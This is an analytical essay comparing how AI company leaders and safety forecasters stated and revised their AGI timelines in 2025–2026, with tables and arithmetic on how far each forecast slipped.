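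Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 Hassabis expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". That remark is too vague to put in the table, because GPT-5 arguably fits the description but isn't AGI by his definition.

### Did he change his mind in March 2025?

Someone who heard only the first two answers could reasonably think he had lost confidence. Between them, the earliest date moved from January 2028 to March 2030, and the midpoint moved from January 2029 to September 2032. The midpoint therefore slipped 44 months in two months, or 22 months for each month that passed. Headlines about "five to ten years" also appeared while Altman and Amodei were sounding bolder.

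The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* presented Hassabis's March forecast as consistent with his August 2024 view that people overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

We can test whether he changed his mind by asking if one set of beliefs could have produced all his answers that year. Suppose that at the start of 2025 he gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2028, 15 percent in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, 30 percent between 2031 and 2034, and 15 percent later or never. These illustrative numbers put his even-odds date around the end of August 2030.

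| His answer | Period it covers | Probability of AGI in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five years (January) | 2028 and 2029 | 30 percent |
| Five to ten years (March) | 2030 to 2034 | 45 percent |
| Just after 2030 (May) | 2030 onwards, or never | 60 percent |
| 50 percent in five to ten years (June) | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 | About 40 percent |
| 50 percent by 2030 (July) | Up to the start of 2030, or to its end | 40 or 55 percent |

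Someone with these beliefs could have given most of the answers. The January range covers two of the three most likely single years, and the March range covers a longer period that contains more of the probability. Which range he gave could depend on whether he was thinking of the most likely years or of how late AGI might arrive. The May and July answers are also consistent with these beliefs, since "by 2030" can mean by the beginning or the end of that year.

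The January answer fits these numbers worst, because he said "probably". If he meant more likely than not, he thought AGI had a better chance of arriving before 2030 than the 40 percent given here. Moving ten percentage points from the 2030s to 2028 and 2029 would be enough to remove the mismatch. So he may have become slightly less confident after January, but by much less than the two ranges suggest.

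In his June answer, he seems much more likely to have meant a 50 percent chance of AGI arriving in the second half of the next ten years. If he meant even odds of it arriving at any point in those ten years, his even-odds date was 2035, and he must have brought it forward by about five years in the month before he spoke to Fridman.

Hassabis probably didn't push back his forecast in March, but he can still be blamed for the confusion. A government planning around his January answer would have wanted to be ready by 2028, while one planning around his March answer could have thought it had until at least 2030. He could have avoided this by giving the probability in January instead of waiting until the summer.

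### Brin and Legg

Google co-founder Sergey Brin joined Hassabis's interview uninvited at the company's developer conference in May 2025. VentureBeat reported that when the two were asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said "Before" and Hassabis said "Just after", and Brin joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging". According to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025), Hassabis joked in turn that Brin only has to call for AGI, while Hassabis has to work out how to deliver it.

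Hassabis's and Brin's answers may have been only months apart, since someone whose even-odds date is November 2029 has to say "before 2030" and someone whose date is March 2030 has to say "after". They also largely agreed about how to reach AGI. Hassabis wanted to scale up known techniques as far as possible while working on new ones. Brin guessed that better algorithms mattered even more than added computing power, but thought the field was getting both. VentureBeat nevertheless presented their answers as a philosophical divide, and even as a disagreement about superintelligence, though the question was about AGI.

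Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has for more than a decade given AGI about even odds of arriving by 2028, so his forecast has not slipped. In the illustrative numbers above, Hassabis's probability for the end of that year is only 25 percent. Part of this difference may come from their definitions of AGI, since Hassabis requires more than Legg's standard of a competent person.

Google DeepMind was more guarded as an organisation. In April 2025 its researchers published a paper on the dangers of AGI in which they said it could arrive by 2030 (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). Like Anthropic in its letter to the White House, they described this only as a possibility.

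### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Hassabis defines AGI as a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He also wants it to perform consistently, with no surprising weaknesses. That makes his standard broader than the one in OpenAI's charter.

Judging by his examples, the standard is also high. In January 2025 he asked whether an AI could invent the game of Go, rather than just play it well, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. Almost no person could do either. He seems to mean an AI that could do everything the best human minds have done, which is closer to Amodei's Nobel Prize winners than to a well-educated adult. The extra requirement of consistency could explain some of the gap between his dates and Amodei's.

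In the same interview he said AI lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. Hierarchical planning means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and planning at each level. In March he added that AI needed better world models, an internal understanding of how the physical world behaves. He said researchers had made progress on world models but didn't yet know the best way to combine them with planning. In a later podcast, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he also named continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

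Reasoning was the first of these to seem like less of a problem. By May 2025 he thought the new reasoning models might already be part of one of the breakthroughs AGI needed. Planning has improved too, at least in software. A year later he told Axios that agents were "really happening now". But an agent can be useful without being able to plan a project lasting months.

In January 2026 Hassabis still listed continual learning as a missing capability, saying it "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said that better memory and more efficient use of a model's context also needed work. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. Amodei thinks a long enough context might make continual learning unnecessary, so he and Hassabis could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

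Invention was also still on the list. At Davos he distinguished between solving an existing problem and "coming up with the question in the first place", which he thought was much harder. By that standard, OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results count for less than they might seem to where they answered questions people had already asked. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI in October 2026. The test sounds like his January 2025 question about relativity. It would be hard to run on an ordinary model, which has already been trained on Einstein's work, so a fair version would need a model trained only on what physicists knew before Einstein published.

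He also still required consistency. In a conversation with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, which The AI Corner summarised in August 2026, he said that current systems were impressive but too uneven to qualify as AGI.

### Is five years long enough?

A critic who quoted the podcast on the Effective Altruism Forum found it remarkable that Hassabis could list so many missing abilities and then immediately say AGI was three to five years away. Researchers have worked on most of these abilities for decades, with papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning going back to the early 1990s, and Hassabis doesn't seem sure that his list is complete. The critic also argued that companies spend most of their money on scaling up language models and very little on the new science Hassabis says they need. The critic suggested forecasting each ability separately, and guessed that most people who did so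 would give later dates for AGI.

The arithmetic supports that guess if the problems are independent. Suppose there are four of them, and each has a 70 percent chance of a solution within five years. The chance of solving all four is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

With only two problems, it would be 49 percent.

Hassabis himself spoke at Davos of "one or two missing ingredients", and told Hall that he expected to need one or two breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or of the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. One breakthrough may supply several of the missing abilities. For example, a model that kept learning from experience would have a long-term memory, and it might also become more consistent as it learned from its mistakes.

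How likely one or two such breakthroughs are depends on how often they come. If they arrive at random at a rate of r per year, the chances of getting them within t years are

at least one: 1 − e^(−rt)

at least two: 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

AlphaGo's famous match was in 2016, and the transformer dates from 2017. Adding the reasoning models of 2024, which is generous, makes about three breakthroughs in a decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in five years is 78 percent, and the chance of at least two is 44 percent. Greenblatt had in mind a rate of one per decade for the largest breakthroughs in automating software engineering, which lowers the chances to 39 and 9 percent.

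So even odds of AGI by 2030 is a defensible forecast if big ideas keep coming as fast as they have since 2016, but it is too optimistic if that decade was unusually productive. The calculation also makes the forecast look more plausible than it should, because it assumes the breakthroughs will be the ones AGI needs. However, breakthroughs could come faster than before, since far more people work on AI now than in 2016 and AI has begun to help them.

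The best reply to the point about decades-old problems is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system for predicting protein structures that won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. It shows that a problem can stay open for half a century and then be solved within a few years once the tools are ready. Biologists had spent about 50 years working out some 150,000 structures by experiment, out of around 200 million known proteins. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that most people had thought there wouldn't be enough data or good enough algorithms for another 10 or 20 years. DeepMind started the project after the AlphaGo match and had largely solved the problem by 2020.

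But Hassabis chose protein folding partly because it had a clear objective and a database to learn from. Nobody has a comparable way to score an original scientific question, and continual learning is hard to measure with one number, so his success with AlphaFold is weaker evidence about the abilities still on his list.

In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he also said that he would back Google to make any missing breakthroughs because its laboratories had made about 90 percent of those behind modern AI. That may be a good reason to expect Google to reach AGI first, but it is little evidence of when. The critic's objection works well against "probably three to five years", but a forecast of even odds by 2030 already leaves a lot of room for the missing ideas to be late.

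### From 2030 to two or three years

Hassabis began to sound more urgent in 2026 before he changed his date. In May he ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated whether to finish that way. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he admitted to deliberately using "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. He still expected AGI around 2030, though he had begun to see 2029 as possible.

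He told Axios he was growing more confident because the industry seemed to have found the right technical path and agents were becoming useful. He also saw a "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents made engineers more productive, though AI systems weren't yet getting better on their own. At Davos he had said that AI might advance faster if systems could improve themselves, but that it wasn't clear this would work without people, especially in the natural sciences, where someone has to test predictions by experiment.

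In his Stanford forecast of 2030 "plus or minus a year", the extra year probably expressed his uncertainty about the central date, with a good chance that AGI would come later still. He is unlikely to have meant that AGI was nearly certain to arrive between 2029 and 2031, because he complained in the same talk that some of his peers were "way too certain", and he gave Hall odds of about 50 percent for 2030.

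In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive during a reorganisation that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He said that AGI was "close at hand" and that giving up daily operations would let him concentrate on its broader development (*Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026).

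In October, he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. This time he had changed his mind, and he said so. His central date in May had been about the middle of 2030, and the midpoint of the new range is April 2029. The date had moved 14 months earlier in five months, a slippage of about −2.8.

Measured from January 2025, his forecast had hardly moved. The midpoint of his original three to five years was January 2029, three months earlier than the new midpoint, and the entire October 2026 range falls inside the January 2025 range. His slippage over those 21 months was 0.1. The January forecast may have been a little too optimistic for what he believed in 2025, but by October 2026 his beliefs matched it.

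The October reports don't give a probability, so we can't tell how confident he was. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he still expected AGI to differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas, so he hadn't relaxed his definition to get the earlier date.

According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis based the shorter forecast partly on the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and hoped to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. This is weak support for an earlier AGI date. Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, which Hassabis described at Stanford as a specialised system, and such a system can design good drugs without being any closer to learning continually or inventing a theory.

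## xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

The leaders of these four companies disagreed widely about AGI in 2025. Elon Musk of xAI said that AI smarter than any human would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence thought AI that learns as well as a person might take until 2045. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called superintelligence "in sight" without naming a year, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft thought AGI was the wrong thing to measure.

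Critics often attribute predictions that AGI will arrive soon to money, since a company that needs investors has a reason to say its product will soon change the world. If money were the whole explanation, leaders with large stakes in AI would give early dates, and leaders at the same company would roughly agree.

### Musk's dates stay about two years away

In April 2024 Musk told the head of Norway's wealth fund that AGI, if it means AI smarter than the smartest human, was "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that his best guess was around the end of 2025. The writer jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, judged a similar forecast he made in 2024 "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to score. That seems right, since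 at the end of 2025 models were better than most people at mathematics but couldn't keep learning from experience.

In June 2025, Elon Musk said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". In September he wrote that xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with Grok 5, its next model, and added, "Never thought that before", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*. A month later he put the chance at 10 percent and rising.

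These statements are consistent only if Musk expected superintelligence to come mostly from a later version of Grok or from a competitor. The 10 percent estimate is still his most careful forecast, because it gives a probability for a particular model and isn't a number someone would choose just to sell Grok 5.

In December, Elon Musk told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI as soon as 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*. He also said that if xAI survived the next two to three years, it could beat its competitors. Digital Watch's *xAI could reach AGI by 2026 as the AI race intensifies* noted that his dates for AGI had shifted before.

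They shifted again in 2026. The right-hand columns show the latest date that each statement allows.

| When | Musk's words | Latest date | Months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | 24 |
| June 2025 | "next year for sure" | December 2026 | 18 |
| January 2026 | "no later than next year" | December 2027 | 23 |
| September 2026 | "by the end of next year or maybe 2028, at the latest" | December 2028 | 27 |

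The latest date in Musk's forecasts moved 32 months later in 29 months, a slippage of 1.1. The date he seemed to favour moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, a slippage of 0.8. For more than two years, Musk has been saying that AI will surpass people within about two years.

Another of Musk's forecasts, worded slightly differently each time, has stayed five years away, so its date has slipped by as much time as has passed (a slippage of 1). In April 2024 he expected the total computing of AI to exceed that of all humans in five years. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI would be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031, "call it five years from now", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In July he again said five years in an interview with The Economist, which Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) summarised.

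Since 2024, Musk's predicted dates have only moved later, though journalists have sometimes reported the opposite. In *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, Mehta (2026) wrote that Musk had "once again brought forward his timeline". That is true compared with his 2017 prediction, when he expected AI to outperform people at everything between about 2030 and 2040.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, compared the April 2024 forecast with a post of 31 August 2026, in which Musk expected AI to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote, correctly, that Musk had only quietly pushed back the date. Marcus had offered to bet him a million dollars on each forecast and got no reply.

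The two forecasts aren't of quite the same event, though. The new one is harder to meet in one respect, because an AI could be smarter than any one person overall and still be worse than a specialist at some digital task, but easier in another, because it leaves out physical work. Three weeks later Musk forecast that AI would "beat all fields", which may include laboratory science, and allowed another year for it.

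Marcus's scoring is too harsh on AI. He counted approximately zero successes on ten challenges he set for AI in late 2024. One was to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. By January 2026, a reader of jessicata's list thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do that, and models have improved a lot since.

Musk's most recent statement is that superintelligence is already here. On 22 November 2026 he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mark (2026), in *Elon Musk*. Two months earlier he had expected AI to beat people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028. It seems likelier that he meant less by "superintelligence" than he had in 2025, though something may have convinced him that it had happened a year early. He also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" that day about something much narrower, a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving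 software, according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity*.

### Two views at Meta

In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. "Developing superintelligence is now in sight", he concluded. He gave no date, but he called the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for how people would use the technology.

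He didn't define superintelligence either. He described what a personal one would do for its owner, such as help them reach their goals or be a better friend. A good assistant on smart glasses could arguably do those things without being better than the best humans at anything. We can't say whether the forecast has held, because he gave no year and no test.

He was much more precise about code. In April 2025 he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts", referring to coding agents that Meta was building to help with its own AI research. He said he didn't mean autocomplete. jessicata's list has the full quotation.

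Zuckerberg's forecast was more cautious than Amodei's 90 percent within three to six months. He said "most", allowed until October 2026, and limited the claim to a part of Meta where people would adopt AI early. It very probably came true. Anthropic had passed that level months before the deadline, and programmers at other companies could buy the same models.

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Zuckerberg made both statements, and he didn't believe that language models could reach human-level AI. In March 2025 he told Kantrowitz that nobody would reach it just by scaling them up, and that there was no chance of it happening within two years. He had argued for years that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works. He wanted to build systems that predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan, which is close to what Hassabis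 means by world models.

LeCun's two years and Anthropic's window for powerful AI both end in March 2027, so at least one of the two forecasts will have failed by then, provided that powerful AI counts as human-level. Even if LeCun is right about March, he could still be wrong about language models in the longer run. Today's models also learn from trial and error as well as from text, so if a company reached human-level AI this way, he could say that it had done more than scale up a language model.

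LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". On an earnings call later that month, Zuckerberg said that talented individuals at Meta were single-handedly finishing projects that used to need big teams. Neither man had moved towards the other's position, though Zuckerberg was talking about how useful AI was at work, and LeCun could agree with that.

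### Microsoft's change of tone

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was the least enthusiastic of the leaders about AGI. He told Patel in February 2025 that a company's claim to have reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would look instead for the world economy to grow by 10 percent a year. This is a demanding test, because world growth is normally around 3 percent. It is also slow, because a new technology takes years to spread through an economy. AI could be able to do every office job in laboratory tests well before growth rose. By Nadella's standard AGI hadn't arrived by September 2026, when Marcus wrote that AI had scarcely moved the global economy.

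Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was at first almost as cautious. In December 2024 he told The Verge that AGI might need two to five more generations of chips, which could take up to ten years, and that anyone who spoke with certainty was going too far. During 2025 he became more excited about agents. In a remark that jessicata recorded, he said that AI able to act over "infinitely long time horizons" would basically exist by the end of 2026. Agents can run for a very long time if people let them, but the best public models had a time horizon of only 27 hours in November 2026, so the forecast looks wrong if "infinitely" is meant even roughly literally.

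In February 2026 Suleyman went further and said that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Fortune's headline changed this to "all white-collar work". The end of that range is August 2027, only weeks after Greenblatt's deadline for Anthropic, and Greenblatt's test for powerful AI also included office work. So within about fourteen months Suleyman had gone from warning against certainty to making a forecast nearly as bold as Anthropic's. We can't calculate how far his date moved, because his 2024 forecast was about AGI and his 2026 forecast was about office work. But it would be odd to expect AI to automate most office tasks by 2027 and still think AGI might be most of a decade away.

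Microsoft had a motive for each position. Until October 2025 it stood to lose access to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI declared AGI, so it had reason to make AGI sound distant or meaningless. After the two companies revised their agreement, Microsoft no longer faced that loss and was building advanced models of its own, which Suleyman had to promote. The timing is consistent with these motives, but the models also became much better at office work and programming over the same months, and many people without a stake in Microsoft shortened their forecasts too.

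### Sutskever's five to twenty years

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had no product when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that can learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "I think like 5 to 20" years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045.

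He gave no probability. If he meant to leave a 10 percent chance on either side of his range, he gave the system only a 10 percent chance of arriving by November 2030, while Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance by about the same time.

From 2012 to 2020, he said, researchers made progress by trying out ideas. Then they found that training bigger models on more text reliably worked, and from 2020 to 2025 companies mostly did that. The supply of text is finite, so they have turned to reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power for fairly little learning. He agreed that models a hundred times larger would be different, but didn't believe they would transform everything. In his view the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

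He thinks more scale isn't enough, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They need far more examples than a person does to learn the same skill, and they are harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking through problems and showing how she works, but a model usually needs a long series of tasks with checkable answers.

Sutskever allowed that evolution may explain why people learn some skills quickly. LeCun's well-known example is that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but driving relies on eyesight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. They didn't need algebra or programming. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, Sutskever argued, they must have a better general method of learning, not just useful knowledge they were born with.

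This is a strong argument that a better method exists, but a weaker one about dates. Sutskever agreed that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, despite learning inefficiently. A company has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as it can afford, so it may accept training that takes a thousand times more examples than a person would need. Inefficient learning matters most where examples are scarce, as in a new job or a new field of science.

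Sutskever may also be predicting a different event from Amodei. He pointed out that a human isn't an AGI in the usual sense, since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. He has in mind a system like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", who knows little at first but can become a doctor or a programmer. Amodei thinks powerful AI might not need to learn this way. So Anthropic could be right about powerful AI in 2027 and Sutskever right that a humanlike learner is at least five years away, though powerful AI that soon would probably surprise Sutskever.

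Sutskever said that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder. The clarified claim is easier to defend after a year in which time horizons doubled faster than ever, but it is also harder to test, since almost any amount of progress is compatible with something important being missing.

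His view gets some support from Greenblatt's finding that the models of 2026 had poor research judgement. A model that generalised as well as a person might have learned better judgement from all its practice on easier problems.

### Whether the dates follow the money

Not everyone with a large stake in AI gives an early date. SSI had raised $3 billion, and Sutskever told Patel that when Meta offered to buy the company, it was seeking more at a valuation of $32 billion. He had as direct a financial interest in AI as almost anyone, but he gave the longest range of years. LeCun publicly called language models inadequate while working for a company that was spending heavily on them.

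A subtler theory is that leaders say whatever suits their own company, and Sutskever's argument fits it well. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised in total. If scale decides everything, SSI has little chance, so it needs investors to believe that new ideas matter more. As evidence, Sutskever noted that researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the deep learning boom, on two chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But he accepted Patel's reply that people were convinced by the transformer only as they tested it at ever larger scales, and SSI would need much more computing power for such tests.

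The theory explains Sutskever's date less well, since a company without revenue asks a lot of investors when it tells them to wait until 2045. Critics would also have attributed a two-year prediction to his need for money. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* says that all three men were "shaped by the positions they occupy", which is surely true but would apply to any prediction they made.

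Readers can learn more from whether a leader's forecast changes when his interests do. LeCun's forecast stayed the same. Since leaving Meta he has had a company whose prospects depend on language models falling short, but he held the same view at Meta, whose interests ran the other way. He seems to have started the company because of that view.

Marcus argues that Musk's errors are "invariably" in the direction that raises his share price, and they do all run one way. But Musk's need for investors has varied, while the latest date he allows has stayed about two years away. In April 2024, when xAI was seeking billions of dollars, it was 24 months away. In early 2026 it was 23 months away. He was then preparing to list SpaceX, which had just absorbed xAI, and the departure of half of xAI's founding team threatened to complicate the sale, as Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*. In September, when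 SpaceX was a public company, it was 27 months away. If he had been shortening his forecasts to sell shares, we might expect them to lengthen more after the sale, although he still benefits from a high share price.

Musk's optimism may be mostly a habit. At Davos he advised people to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". In the same conversation he predicted that Tesla would be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027 and that space would be the cheapest place for AI data centres within three years. His companies sell robots and rockets as well as AI, so it is hard to tell how much of his optimism is habit and how much is commercial interest.

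Selection could also produce a link between money and early AGI dates, even if everyone is honest. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start companies to build it and to get funding from investors. Their forecasts would then be sincere but still too early on average. jessicata noticed something similar when collecting predictions about 2025. Most of them had overestimated progress, but people who expect little to happen in the next year rarely say so publicly.

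## How safety forecasters weighed the lab heads' claims after GPT-5

Most safety forecasters, who estimate AI timelines mainly to judge the risks, ended 2025 with later dates than they had started it with, but few believed progress had stalled. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's date only a 6 percent chance of proving right. He wrote in the same post that AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2030 and 2035 respectively. Even the best-known sceptics had shortened their timelines. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that LeCun and Marcus used to think an AI able to replace a human worker was decades off, and now put it at about ten years.

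### Later dates, but no plateau

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. In August, after GPT-5, he lowered these to about 15 and 45 percent. This raised the chance he gave to 2029 through 2032 from about 25 to about 30 percent.

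He had thought eight-hour horizons possible by then if companies did far more reinforcement learning and trained much bigger models. They did both, and no very large jump followed. He now expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. That allows about 5.2 doublings between GPT-5 and the start of 2028:

2.3 × 2^5.2 ≈ 85 hours

This is about two working weeks. But Greenblatt thought automation might speed up AI research substantially only once models could do month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, which on this trend was four years away. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require horizons to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25 percent chance. Even then, he thought automating all research engineering would probably take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI research perhaps another 3 to 18 months. METR later put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110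 days, so the pace since then has been much closer to the 96 days he thought unlikely than to the 170 he expected.

Greenblatt also rejected the idea that AI progress had followed an S-shaped curve and flattened soon after GPT-4. He took the gains of 2025 as evidence that fairly fast improvement would continue for longer, though he acknowledged that the data also fitted a single jump with o3 in April followed by ordinary progress.

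A reader reasonably asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 didn't use a much better pretrained model, and he took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw little to gain from further pretraining. But in 2026 Anthropic trained a much bigger model, Mythos, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessors. According to 80,000 Hours, it seemed to bring six months of progress in three months.

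Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the dates by which the two men gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The last row of the table adds the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

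| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 at about the time of a conversation with Greenblatt, so we shouldn't treat their views as independent. In November he added that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's reasons for changing his forecast had less to do with GPT-5. In July he corrected errors in the group's forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI could slow programmers down. In November he changed it again because of early results from a new model. 80,000 Hours reports that the group had overlooked that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that including this added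 one to two years.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date slipped by about 3.3 years for each year that passed, and Lifland's by 4.7. Anthropic's date slipped by at most 2.1 years a year. Publishing revisions lets readers see what changed a forecaster's mind, but it doesn't make any one of his dates more stable than a lab head's.

Newspapers made the shift look bigger than it was. Several compared 2027, the authors' single most likely year, with a new median estimate of around 2030. Some also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's estimates.

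### The technical case for a slowdown

The argument for later dates began with the disappointing finding that reasoning models' skill at problems with checkable answers mostly didn't carry over to errands such as booking a flight. People had good reason to hope it would, because earlier training to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that he now expected AGI later, because he had seen this kind of carryover as one plausible route to very rapid progress.

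This part of the case held up fairly well in the first half of 2026. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm. The model hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too, as 80,000 Hours notes, but the model did far worse at running a café than at programming.

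80,000 Hours also questioned how the reasoning models had improved. They reasoned better, but it attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to their thinking for much longer before answering, drawing mainly on the work of Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI. The distinction matters because a company trains a model once but pays for thinking time with every question. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but increasing it to a hundred minutes for everyday questions would take more chips than the world has.

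Companies could put the computing power into more reinforcement learning instead. But Ord estimated that this might be only one-millionth as efficient as pretraining. Some rough arithmetic shows how the figure could be so small. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) that it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages and then find out only whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, that verdict carries on average

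H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, H is about 0.08. Spread over an attempt of 100,000 tokens, that is slightly less than a millionth of a bit per token, whereas a token of ordinary text can easily supply a whole bit.

The calculation's main weakness is probably that it treats every bit as equally useful. Several AI researchers told 80,000 Hours that reinforcement learning had made models capable of things they couldn't do before at any price. Older models almost never completed tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models ran, while newer ones often complete tasks that take people hours. The research group Epoch AI replied to Ord that his data were thin and came from early models such as o1 and o3. It added that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to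 tenfold a year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent $4,500 a question to pass a difficult reasoning test in late 2024, and matched the result a year later for $11 a question.

The argument about thinking time has fared worst. Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research found that when AIs succeed at METR's tasks, they cost about 3 percent of what a person would, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. Models write far more than they used to mainly because people give them bigger jobs. At 3 percent, a company could let a model think roughly thirty times as long before it cost as much as a person. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours largely withdrew its claim that the cost of thinking would hold AI back in the next few years.

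In January, 80,000 Hours had already doubted the case for a slowdown. Each time companies had exhausted one way of using more computing power, they had found something else to scale up. A firmer limit may come between about 2028 and 2032, when AI will be using so much of the world's supply of chips and electricity that companies can't keep growing by taking these from other industries. Many forecasters therefore think that if AGI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it could take much longer.

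### Epoch AI's index

The measurements didn't show a slowdown, despite these reasons to expect one. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 40 benchmarks, by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares this with METR's time horizons, which accelerated by a smaller 40 percent in October 2024.

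Progress continued, but how much it sped up is less certain. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the estimate of the earlier, slower pace depends partly on them. Progress may also have been fastest right after the first reasoning models came out. By Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024 and o3 about 147 in April 2025, a rate of nearly 18 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion of a jump around o3, but it is only weak evidence because each score could be off by a few points.

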